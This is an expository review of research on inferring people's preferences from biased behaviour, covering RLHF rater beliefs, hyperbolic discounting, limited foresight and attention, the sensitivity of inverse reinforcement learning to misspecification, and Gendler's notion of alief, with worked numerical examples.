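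A rater can also be wrong about what a system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. A rater who thinks the car will drive perfectly after training might prefer that road, and a car that learns from her answers but still drives imperfectly might go over the edge. In the paper's model, the rater compares two pieces of behaviour with the Boltzmann rule, but values each step by how well things would go if the system then continued as she expects it to.

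In simulations, a system that learned from such comparisons had to act at random some fraction of the time, and the simulated rater assumed either the right fraction or a wrong one. The right assumption gave the best results at three of the four levels of randomness. With no randomness, the system's average score was 7.9 if the rater assumed none and 3.5 if she assumed that half its actions would be random. When 10% of actions were random, assuming no randomness gave better results than assuming the true level.

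Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs affect their answers. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both within the law. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than people who had seen the good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from those who saw no video.

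The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because many failed attention checks, and it used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Alternatively, seeing a crash may have made people care more about safety without changing what they thought the car could do. Their written comments after the crash video described the car as less capable, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but the two effects could easily occur together.

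Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour as training goes on. Others try to correct for people's beliefs afterwards. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), for example, aim to separate people's goals from their possibly mistaken beliefs about how their environment works, so that mistakes about consequences do not end up in the reward function.

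If a false belief is the explanation, correcting it should change the behaviour. A walker who wanted noodles and found the shop closed should not take the same detour the next day. If she does, her belief about the shop was not the reason. Likewise, if the rater learns that the hand never touched the ball and still prefers that clip, a false belief about the hand was not the reason for the preference.

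### Preferences that reverse with time

The donut walk has an explanation even if the walker knows everything about the town. She may have wanted to eat at the cafe until she got close to the donuts. Evans and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward at a delay of d is

value = reward / (1 + k × d)

where k measures how strongly the person discounts. Suppose k is 1 per day and she can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. The $100 is worth 100 to her and the $110 is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, and she prefers to wait for the $110. As the dates approach, she changes her mind. With nine days to go until the first payment, both are worth 10, and after that she prefers the $100. Exponential discounting rules this out.

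The formula does not determine how she plans. That also depends on what she expects to do later. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive planner, who assumes that her later choices will follow her present valuation, from a sophisticated planner, who correctly predicts that she will value things differently when she gets there. Both calculate the value of an action like this:

value of action = its reward / (1 + k × d) + expected value of what follows, starting at delay d + 1

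To work out what follows, each planner has to predict her own next action. The naive planner assumes she will still evaluate her options as if they were some time away. The sophisticated planner correctly assumes that the delay will be zero when she acts.

Evans and colleagues call the naive walker Alice and the sophisticated one Beth. Suppose k is 1 per step for both, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe is worth 24. The first donut shop is four steps away and the second is five. The cafe is eight steps away by the short route, which passes the second donut shop, and ten by the long route.

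| Destination | Value from the start | Value at the second donut shop's door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First donut shop | 10 / 5 = 2.0 | |
| Second donut shop | 10 / 6 = 1.7 | 10 / 1 = 10 |
| Cafe by the short route | 24 / 9 = 2.7 | 24 / 4 = 6 |
| Cafe by the long route | 24 / 11 = 2.2 | |

Alice heads for the cafe by the short route because she values that option most, at 2.7. At the door of the donut shop, a donut is worth 10 to her and the cafe only 6, so she goes in. Beth foresees that the short route would lead her into the second donut shop, which is worth 1.7, so she takes the long route. If the long route were blocked, she would go straight to the first donut shop, since she expects to end up eating a donut anyway.

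An observer who sees Alice's walk and knows k and the value of a donut can put limits on the value of the cafe. It must be more than 18, or she would have gone to the first donut shop, and less than 40, or she would have walked on past the second. The limits for Beth are 22 and 40. Above 40, she could trust herself to resist and would have no reason for the detour. Temptation therefore occurs only within a narrow range of rewards.

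When people know that the walker is well informed, they do favour temptation as an explanation. Evans and colleagues split 120 people into two groups and showed each group one of the two walks. Both groups had first seen the same person walk efficiently to the cafe twice. People rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the donut walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. They gave lower ratings to alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

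In a third experiment, participants judged which restaurant the walker preferred. Over three trips, the walker chose the donut shop twice and reached the cafe once, by the detour. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise. The model with hyperbolic discounting gives a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the 50 participants thought so too. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but it is close to an even split. They give a margin of error of 7 points, whereas the usual 95% margin for 50 independent yes-or-no answers is about 14. The result is stronger evidence that people do not simply count the walker's choices than that they agree the walker preferred the cafe.

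#### What the behaviour of such a person can reveal

Even a correct model of discounting may not show what is best for someone. Suppose the donut that the woman eats on her way home gives her pleasure now and harms her tomorrow, and the observer knows that k is 1 per day and knows her reliability exactly. When she is standing outside the shop, tomorrow's harm counts for half. How often she eats donuts therefore reveals only the pleasure minus half the harm. If that difference is 0.25, the pleasure could be 1 and the harm 1.5, in which case donuts are bad for her overall, or the pleasure could be 0.3 and the harm 0.1, in which case they are good for her.

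Skalse and Abate conclude more generally that, when people discount non-exponentially, IRL usually cannot recover enough of the reward function to identify the policy that would be best under it. Observing more evenings outside the donut shop would not help, because each one reveals the same difference.

Observers who want to know what a time-inconsistent person values should look for decisions that she makes in advance. If the woman had to decide the day before whether to pass the shop, she would give the pleasure half its full weight and the later harm a third. She would be indifferent in the first case (0.5 against 0.5) and favour the donut in the second (0.15 against 0.03). Observers still need to assume that the undiscounted total is what matters to her, and no choice she makes can establish that.

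Hyperbolic discounting predicts that preferences reverse as one option gets close. It cannot explain a puzzling choice that timing doesn't affect, such as one a person makes both a month ahead and on the day, or one where neither option involves a delay. A reversal at the predicted time is stronger evidence for time inconsistency in general than for hyperbolic discounting in particular, because two interacting systems inside one person can also produce it.

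### Limited foresight

A person who discounts hyperbolically still considers distant consequences, though she gives them little weight. Another possibility is that she does not think that far ahead. In the study of street crossing and highway driving, Kim and colleagues built this into the planner. They trained several policies on one shared reward function, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps. Beyond that point, each policy used a learned estimate of how well things would go. On the street, the policies looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. On the highway, they looked between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. A separate component then learned how much weight each policy should get in each situation:

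P(action | situation) = Σ P(depth | situation) × P(action | situation, depth)

Each model's accuracy on street layouts and traffic scenarios kept out of the training data shows where the improvement over standard IRL came from.

| Model | Street | Highway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard IRL, with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
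| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the street, most of the improvement came from switching to a single limited depth of foresight, while on the highway, letting the depth vary mattered more. Direct imitation was still the most accurate. It has an advantage because it is trained only to predict the next action and doesn't have to explain that action by a goal. But the gap in accuracy also means that the participants' behaviour contained regularities that the best model of reward and foresight missed.

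The fitted reward function differed clearly from a summary of participants' behaviour. Kim and colleagues divided the street task into ten types of situation by the walker's position and the nearest car. The reward function favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, although participants stood still more often in six. The model therefore attributes much of their waiting to how they plan rather than to a preference for standing still.

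It is less clear that the inferred depth measures how far people really looked ahead. Near a vehicle, the inferred depth shifted towards shorter foresight on the street but longer foresight on the highway. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about impulsive action showed a larger shift on the highway (p = 0.003, after allowing for their task scores). The result on the street was weaker (p = 0.080). The size of the highway shift varied a lot when the researchers retrained the model on the same data. They describe depth as a proxy and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

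Such a test would also show when the explanation is wrong. If someone makes the same choice when she has plenty of time to think, or when the bad consequence comes immediately, a short planning horizon cannot be the cause.

### Limited attention

A driver may look far enough ahead and still overlook the ice on the road. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* starts from the idea that people plan with a simplified picture of the situation, which contains only some of the objects in it. A driver overtaking on the highway needs to consider the car in front and the car in the next lane, but can ignore one parked at the roadside. In the model, each object costs one unit of effort to keep in mind. The value of a picture is therefore

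value of picture = expected reward from planning with it − number of objects in it

The driver's habits also affect what she notices. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might look for ice by default, while someone from southern California might not. The model adds a bias for each type of object, and the probability of each picture rises exponentially with the sum of its value and the biases. The driver then drives in the real world using the plan that would be optimal if her picture were accurate.

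Suppose a driver has a bias of −10 against noticing ice. If overlooking a patch would leave her 6 worse off on average, noticing it has a total advantage of 6 − 1 − 10 = −5, and she notices it less than 1% of the time. If a slip could send her into a parked car, so that overlooking the ice would leave her 40 worse off on average, the total advantage is 29 and she almost certainly notices it. She therefore looks careless at one patch and careful at the next, although her desires and bias are the same at both.

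The observer has to infer the driver's biases from how she drives. In a test of attention-aware inverse planning, 1,000 simulated drivers with different biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars each made 125 trips. The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well but had more trouble with parked cars, because biases are harder to measure when the mistakes they could cause are more serious. Hitting a parked car is so serious that almost any driver attends to it, so the bias rarely affects what she does.

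They also tried the method on ten scenes from real traffic recordings, with 215 simulated drivers whose biases concerned how other vehicles were moving. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover these biases reliably.

The method estimated biases only for simulated drivers, who chose their pictures the way the method assumes. The results show that a bias can be recovered if people work like the model, but not whether they do. The simulated drivers also kept the same picture for a whole trip, whereas a real driver might notice the ice halfway. The observer also knew the reward function in advance, which is reasonable for a driver who wants to arrive without crashing. In most preference inference, though, the reward is unknown, and an observer who has to infer both the reward and the bias might mistake a driver who overlooks ice for one who enjoys sliding on it.

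Drawing the driver's attention to the ice is one way to tell these explanations apart. If she overlooked it, a warning should make her steer around it. If she drives over the ice while looking straight at it and describing the danger, inattention isn't the explanation.

### What these checks leave unexplained

The visitor who will not step onto the glass walkway passes all these checks. She and the observer can both see everything that matters. She sincerely says the glass is safe, and she might even let her children run across it. No reward or penalty is far off, she has as long as she likes to think, and she is paying full attention to the glass.

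An observer can make the one-attitude model predict her refusal by adding a large negative reward for being frightened, and she may in fact hate the feeling. But if she has only one set of beliefs, and she believes the glass will hold, the model can't explain why standing on it frightens her more than standing on concrete. The observer would have to add the fear as a separate assumption, and do so again for the next harmless thing that alarms her.

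Limited attention could explain the hiring manager's circular preferences if a different quality stood out in each pair of candidates, such as experience in one pair and charm in another. In that case, the circle should disappear when he sees the same full list of qualities for every comparison. If it remains, there is no fixed score for each candidate for a bias to distort.

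## Checking the bias model and learning biases from data

Correcting for the wrong bias can backfire. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. She works several long nights and still misses the deadline, probably because she underestimated the work. But an observer who assumes that she discounts hyperbolically, and so cares mostly about the present, might conclude that she enjoys writing at night. An assistant that acted on this conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

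### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

To measure such errors, researchers need to know the true reward, and they can't get it by asking people, whose answers may be biased too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people whose rewards and biases they had chosen themselves. A rational planner values each situation by looking at what could follow it:

value now = highest, over actions, of Σ P(next situation) × (reward + γ × value of next situation)

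The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of irrational planner by changing parts of this formula. Replacing "highest" with a Boltzmann choice adds random error. Changing the probabilities makes the person optimistic, pessimistic or wrong about how much control she has. Changing the reward makes losses weigh more than gains. One planner judges an experience by its best moment instead of its total, two are short-sighted in different ways, and one discounts hyperbolically.

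Each simulated person lived in a small random world with 10 situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 actions, applied Bayes' rule exactly and received a score:

log loss = −ln P(true reward function | behaviour)

The score is 0 if the observer is certain of the truth and rises without limit as the probability it gives the truth approaches zero. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as merely noisy, it could score higher, meaning worse, than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, the probabilities it started with.

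This can happen with the office worker's snacks. Suppose the apple is worth 1 more to him than the crisps, but putting the crisps at eye level adds 2 to their attraction without making them any better for him. At reliability 1, he buys crisps 73% of the time. The observer starts with three equally likely hypotheses (apple better by 1, no difference, crisps better by 1), so the prior's log loss is ln 3, or 1.1. After seeing him buy seven bags of crisps and three apples, an observer who allows only for random error gives the true hypothesis a probability of about 1%, for a loss of 4.4. An observer who knows about the effect of eye level gives it 74%, for a loss of 0.3.

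Chan and colleagues found that the observer's model of the bias need not be exact. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still gave better results than the Boltzmann rule. The same was true of assuming steep discounting when the person was planning only a few steps ahead, and vice versa. But these wrong models were similar to the right one, so the results offer little reassurance when an observer attributes the student's late nights to discounting and she had in fact misjudged the time.

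### When a bias reveals more than rational choice

Chan and colleagues found that a correctly informed observer could learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, though they had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. This happened at one or more strengths for seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, all except the one that changed the reward. Many other strengths made inference worse.

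Suppose a walker can reach a donut shop in two minutes or a cafe in ten. The observer knows that the cafe is worth 4 to her and thinks a donut is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If she considers both places, she goes to the cafe whatever a donut is worth, so the observer learns nothing and the log loss stays at ln 2, or 0.69. If she looks only five minutes ahead, she stops for a donut if it is worth 1 and walks past if it is worth 0, so one walk reduces the loss to zero. This works only if the observer knows how far ahead she looks. If she stopped for a donut, an observer who thought she had considered the cafe would conclude that she prefers donuts to it.

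Random error can help for a similar reason. Whether an apple is worth 1, 2 or 3 more than crisps, a perfect chooser buys apples every time. At reliability 1, the worker buys them 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who sees enough purchases can infer the difference in value.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. The driver gave one of four weights to keeping up speed and planned three, five or seven steps ahead, and the observer knew how many. The four weights were equally likely, so an observer who inferred nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386.

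| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of recovered reward to true reward | Score when driving by recovered reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learned almost nothing about the weight. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front. The losses are about what we would expect if two of the four weights led to overtaking when drivers planned three steps ahead (ln 2 = 0.693) and one did when they planned five steps ahead (¾ × ln 3 = 0.824).

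The last two columns come from a second method, which returns a single reward function. A similarity of 1 means the relative weights are exactly right, and a score of 1 means the best possible drive. Chan and colleagues started this method's search at the true reward, so its results probably overstate how well it works.

An observer who only wanted to copy a good merge, and didn't need to infer a reward to use on other roads, would still be better off watching the rational driver.

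### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person will be exact, so observers need to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can, and then identify conditions under which the reward error stays small. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(real probability / model's probability) over the person's real choices.

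Hong and colleagues construct a bad case in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether she gets more reward from low numbers or high ones. She follows the Boltzmann rule, except that when the parameter is almost 0, so that low numbers are better for her, she greatly overvalues a tiny interval near 1. The interval can be so narrow that her choice probabilities barely differ from the model's. But if the observer's only data point falls inside it, the observer concludes that the parameter is close to 1. Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any data set with continuous actions. They also point out that she is contrived, since her bias has to favour exactly the actions that the observer happened to record.

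Their positive result is a bound:

expected squared error in reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, to curve downwards everywhere by at least c. So once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid that violates this condition, because going up is best for low and high values of the parameter but not for those in between.

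The bound is most useful when the model is already good. Suppose the true gap between the snacks is 1 in favour of apples, and the observer knows only that it lies between 1 in favour of crisps and 1 in favour of apples. If being at eye level adds only 0.2 to the pull of the crisps, an observer who ignores it but has plenty of data infers a gap of 0.8. The squared error is 0.04, and the bound is 0.047. If being at eye level adds 2, the observer gets the preference backwards and the squared error is 4. The bound is then about 20, which is correct but useless, because the squared error cannot exceed 4 in that range.

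Hong and colleagues found in simulations that smaller biases did lead to smaller errors. They also recorded 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. Models that mixed more of this human behaviour into a near-optimal policy gave better estimates of where the landing pad was. These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer. Mixing in the players' behaviour also guarantees that the model moves closer to how people act, and a researcher guessing at biases has no such guarantee.

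#### Which departures are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which departures from the assumed planner are harmless, given unlimited data. They want the inferred reward function at least to have the same best policies as the true one, and ideally to rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann rule meets the first standard for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. The office worker fails this condition because he usually buys crisps. For the full ranking, the rule can have the wrong value of β but must otherwise be correct, and β must be the same in every situation. A related model, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, can have the wrong weight on the bonus but must also be correct otherwise. The assumption that people always act optimally must be exactly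 right.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose the observer thinks γ is 0.9 and considers a reward function that adds 90 when a woman enters a park and subtracts 100 when she leaves one step later. The changes cancel out, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so her behaviour gives this observer no reason to reject them. If γ is really 0.95, they add up to 90 − 95 = −5, a false penalty for going through the park. Multiplying both changes by ten multiplies the penalty by ten. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for observers who are wrong about what each action leads to.

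These results concern exact agreement, but a nearly correct reward function might be good enough. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure how far apart two reward functions are, and conclude that very mild misspecification can still cause very large errors. They criticise Hong and colleagues for using the ordinary distance between parameters. Doubling every reward changes that distance without changing any decision, and two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together even though they recommend opposite behaviour.

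The two groups' conclusions are easier to reconcile than they look because they rest on different assumptions about the reward function. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward function, including ones with huge bonuses that cancel out. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best, and their experiments leave only one number unknown. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of their negative results may not hold if the observer considers only a restricted set of reward functions. Restricting the set is therefore a practical defence against small modelling errors, provided that it includes the true reward function.

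### Why good predictions are not enough

A wrong model can predict behaviour well, so an observer may not notice the error by checking the model's predictions. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in a 2017 blog post. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. An observer who knows about the goal could get all 100 right, but a couple of small mistakes about how the work serves the goal would bring the accuracy below 99%. An observer who chose the more accurate model would then infer the wrong reward.

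They also simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. After six days, an observer who allowed only for random error was very confident that the task wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finally did it, this observer's estimate returned to roughly where it started, because the observer could explain the whole sequence only as a lot of random error. An observer who also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

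One reply is that the right explanation should better predict finer details, such as which parts of the boring work she does most carefully. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not guaranteed. For example, language models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted the next word better than models that represented it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what she does on day 100.

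### Learning the planner as well as the reward

Because it is easy to assume the wrong bias, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. The no-free-lunch result shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows her rewards in some tasks or that her planning is close to optimal.

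Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network built to imitate the repeated calculation of values. It takes a map and a reward for each square, updates the squares' values ten times, and returns the probability of each action. Training can change the update rule, so the network can learn to plan badly in a consistent way. Every step is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to any reward or planner parameter would affect the fit. The program can then adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both together.

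The first method trains the planner on 7,000 tasks whose rewards are known, then freezes it and infers the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method needs no known rewards. It trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 12 simulated people. Six of them chose without random error. One of these was optimal, and the other five had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence and hyperbolic discounting. The remaining six were the same people with random error added to their choices.

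The main score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. The last column shows how well each method predicted actions after the walls had moved.

| Method | Reward, average of 12 people | Reward, optimal person | Actions predicted, optimal person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
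| Network trained on the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| The same, without optimal training first | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner assuming near-optimal choice | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues were disappointed because the network's approximate planning lost more reward than learning the bias gained. For the optimal person, an exact planner collected 98.1% of the reward, against 87% to 89% for the learning methods, and it also beat them for the other five people without random error. But it collected only 8.7% for the noisy version of the optimal person, and its average over all 12 people was well below theirs. The gap is therefore a reason to improve learned planners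 rather than to prefer an exact planner with the wrong assumptions.

The fifth row is a clear example of the problem that Steinhardt and Evans describe. Without the initial training towards optimal behaviour, the program predicted actions best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Its errors in the planner and the rewards compensated for each other, even in new layouts. The accuracy figures understate how good some methods were, because several actions are often equally good, but this doesn't make the inferred rewards in the fifth row any better.

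#### What later methods changed

Recent work has made the problem easier by giving the program less to learn. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* replaces the general network with a psychological model that has a few adjustable biases. In the traffic scenes, the researchers use one pretrained driving network as the planner and hide from it whatever the simulated driver overlooks. This saves them from training a new planner for each pattern of attention, but they must know the reward in every task.

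In the street-crossing study, Kim, Jeong and colleagues learned people's rewards and foresight together and fixed the rest of the planner.

Villin and colleagues still assume that the person plans nearly rationally, with known reliability, but they choose where to observe the person. After trying every available environment, their method picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. It learned rewards that transferred as well as those from the methods they compared it with, using as little as a fifth as many demonstrations. If the assumed reliability is wrong, their guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the person's behaviour falls short of optimal. This effect is milder than in Skalse and Abate's results, but it relies on the reward being a weighted sum of features the observer already knows.

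None of these three methods can discover a kind of bias that its designers did not anticipate.

### Testing a model before relying on it

An observer can first test the method on simulated people who have the assumed bias and known rewards. If the method cannot recover their rewards, it is unlikely to work on real people. The observer can then give the simulated people a somewhat different bias, or a slightly different discount factor, while keeping the observer's model the same. If the recommended action changes completely, the observer needs either stronger evidence for the model or a narrower set of possible rewards.

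The results should also score better than the prior. In the driving example, an average log loss above 1.386 is worse than treating the four weights as equally likely. This comparison requires known rewards, so with real people the observer has to use tasks where the goal is fairly certain, such as a game played for money. Success on these tasks is weaker evidence that the method works for everyday choices, because people's biases may differ between tasks.

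Finally, the observer should test predictions in situations not used for fitting. Shah and colleagues' results show that even a new layout may not be enough, so the observer should choose a situation where the competing explanations predict different choices. For example, the observer could move the apples to eye level and the crisps to the bottom shelf. If the worker simply likes crisps better by 1 and chooses with random error, he should still buy crisps 73% of the time. If he likes apples better by 1 and eye level adds 2, he should now buy apples 95% of the time. If he buys each about half the time, both models are wrong.

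## Deciding whether a second attitude is present

The visitor who will not step onto the glass walkway seems to hold two attitudes to it. She judges that it is safe, but the sight of the drop still stops her. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have all proposed models in which a person has two evaluations of the same thing, or two belief-like states about it, that can conflict and can both affect behaviour. The term "two-attitude model" covers all of these, and no version is standard. Most contrast an automatic attitude, which is fast, habitual or associative, with a considered attitude, which the person reaches or endorses on reflection. Some papers call these system 1 and system 2.

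An observer who assumes a second attitude must infer at least one more evaluation from the same behaviour, plus a weight for how strongly it counts. The observer therefore needs evidence for the second attitude beyond the odd behaviour itself.

### Gendler's alief

The walkway example comes from *Alief and Belief* (2008), by the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler. She describes the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a horseshoe of glass that extends 70 feet from the rim, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. A reporter there saw a woman clutching the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. Gendler thinks that people who step onto the glass must believe it will hold, since nobody with the slightest doubt would go out at that height. She calls the conflicting state that accompanies this belief an alief.

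An alief is a single state that combines a representation of the situation (a very long way down), a feeling (fear) and preparation for a movement (stepping back). Experience or evolution has linked the three, so something the person sees or thinks can set them off together, whether or not she notices. The alief makes her more likely to retreat but does not by itself make her do so. A wooden porch also sets off aliefs, but they agree with her beliefs, so we don't need to mention them to explain why she walks across.

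Many of Gendler's other examples come from the psychologist Paul Rozin. His volunteers ate a piece of fudge, then hesitated over more of the same fudge when it was shaped like dog faeces. They also threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked than at neutral faces. Another example comes from Gendler's own life. She had left her wallet at home before a trip, so she borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining that she had no wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

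Gendler considers and rejects several ordinary explanations. The woman on the walkway isn't trying to mislead anyone, and she isn't deceiving herself, because she readily says that the glass is safe. She hasn't forgotten that it is safe, or she would do something more drastic than hesitate. Doubt is also a poor explanation, because a dart thrower who half suspected that a dart in the photograph would hurt her friend should feel relieved when it doesn't, and people don't feel that relief.

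The philosopher H. H. Price called similar cases half-beliefs. A man steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but if he is late for a train, he walks under it without a qualm. Gendler doubts that the fear of heights would disappear so easily. She thinks that if her child were in danger on the far side of a glass bridge, she would cross, completely certain that it would hold, and would still shudder. She is guessing about herself rather than reporting an experiment, though most people who dislike heights would probably say the same.

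Imagination is a more serious rival explanation, because people can vividly imagine things they don't believe. In one of Rozin's experiments, people watched sugar being poured into two bottles and labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were then reluctant to eat from the cyanide bottle, perhaps because they imagined that it held poison. In a follow-up four years later, the second label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and people were still reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from that bottle, though somewhat less so. If this label led them to imagine anything, it should have been that there was no cyanide. Gendler concludes that the word set off the association regardless of what the label said about it.

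On her account, an alief depends on how a thing is presented as well as on what it is. Someone can know that "not poison" and "safe to consume" amount to the same thing and still react differently to them. People can imagine almost anything they like, but they can change an alief only indirectly, for example by practice.

Gendler also relied on priming experiments, in which words or images are supposed to affect behaviour without people noticing. In one by John Bargh and colleagues, people who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "bingo" and "retired" walked more slowly to the lift. That evidence is weaker now, because Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing and did not find the effect. The case for alief does not depend on it, because the fear on the walkway and the reluctance to eat the fudge are much easier to observe.

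### The dual-attitudes model

The psychologists Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler proposed a two-attitude model in 2000, in which a person's new attitude can override the old one without replacing it. Suppose a man grew up distrusting people from a neighbouring town and later decided that this was unfair. He follows his new opinion when he has the time and attention to retrieve it, but falls back on the old distrust when he is hurried or distracted. A survey that asked only for his considered opinion would make his change of mind look complete.

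*The Meta–Cognitive Model (MCM) of Attitudes* (Petty, Briñol and DeMarree, 2007) lists three assumptions that two-attitude models often share. The first is that the two attitudes are stored separately in memory. The second is that automatic attitudes are formed by association and considered ones by reasoning. The third is that the two attitudes guide behaviour in different situations, with the automatic attitude guiding it when people act without much thought. A model can keep some of these assumptions and drop others, so evidence against one of them does not refute all two-attitude models.

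Dual attitudes are easier to put into a reward calculation than aliefs, because both attitudes are evaluations on a scale from bad to good. An alief also contains a representation and a movement, so an observer has to decide how to turn the combination into a number.

### Three explanations for one refusal

If the visitor's stated belief does not explain her refusal, the observer has to work out what does. She may have a second belief, that the glass might break. She may have a second desire, to avoid being frightened, which competes with her desire to see the canyon. Or the sight of the drop may set off a reaction that does not divide into a belief and a desire. These explanations are easy to confuse, and the word "alief" adds to the confusion because it sounds like a kind of belief.

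Gendler means the undivided reaction. In the abstract of her 2007 draft, she writes that alief activates behaviour directly, instead of motivating people in combination with a desire. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, credits her with a companion term, "cesire", and defines it as an implicit want that guides reactions. *Alief and Belief* uses the word only in a footnote about what to call a state related to desire roughly as alief is to belief. Gendler adds that she is "utterly agnostic" about what such a state would be, so the definition is not hers. It also fits awkwardly with her theory, because an alief that already includes fear and the readiness to step back does not need a separate want to produce behaviour.

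#### The same refusal in numbers

Suppose the view from the far end of the walkway is worth 10 to the visitor, and staying on the rim is worth 0. Each explanation can make crossing worth −10:

| Explanation | What stops her | Value of crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second belief | A 2% chance of a fall that would cost 1,000 | 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10 |
| Second desire | A fright that would cost 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
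| Automatic reaction | An automatic evaluation of −1, with a weight of 20 | 10 + 20 × (−1) = −10 |

Under the Boltzmann rule with a reliability of 0.2, she refuses 88% of the time in all three cases, so watching her refuse again, even on a hundred more visits, would not favour any one of them over the others.

A bet could help show what she believes. A friend could offer her $1 if the walkway holds all afternoon, provided she pays $100 if it breaks. She should accept if she is sure it will hold, but decline if she thinks there is a 2% chance it will break, because she would then expect to lose about $1. Gendler expects the people in Gendler's examples to bet in line with what they say they believe.

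An engineer's certificate is a more direct test, because it should change a belief. If it convinces the visitor that the risk is only 1 in 1,000, the expected cost of a fall drops from 20 to 1 and crossing becomes worth 9. The certificate does nothing about the fright or the sight of the drop. A carpet over the glass does the reverse. It makes the glass no stronger, but it hides the drop beneath her feet and leaves the view from the far end as good as before. These are the chances that she refuses, supposing that the carpet removes the fright and the reaction completely:

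| Situation | Second belief | Second desire | Automatic reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare glass | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Bare glass, with a certificate | 14% | 88% | 88% |
| Carpet over the glass | 88% | 12% | 12% |

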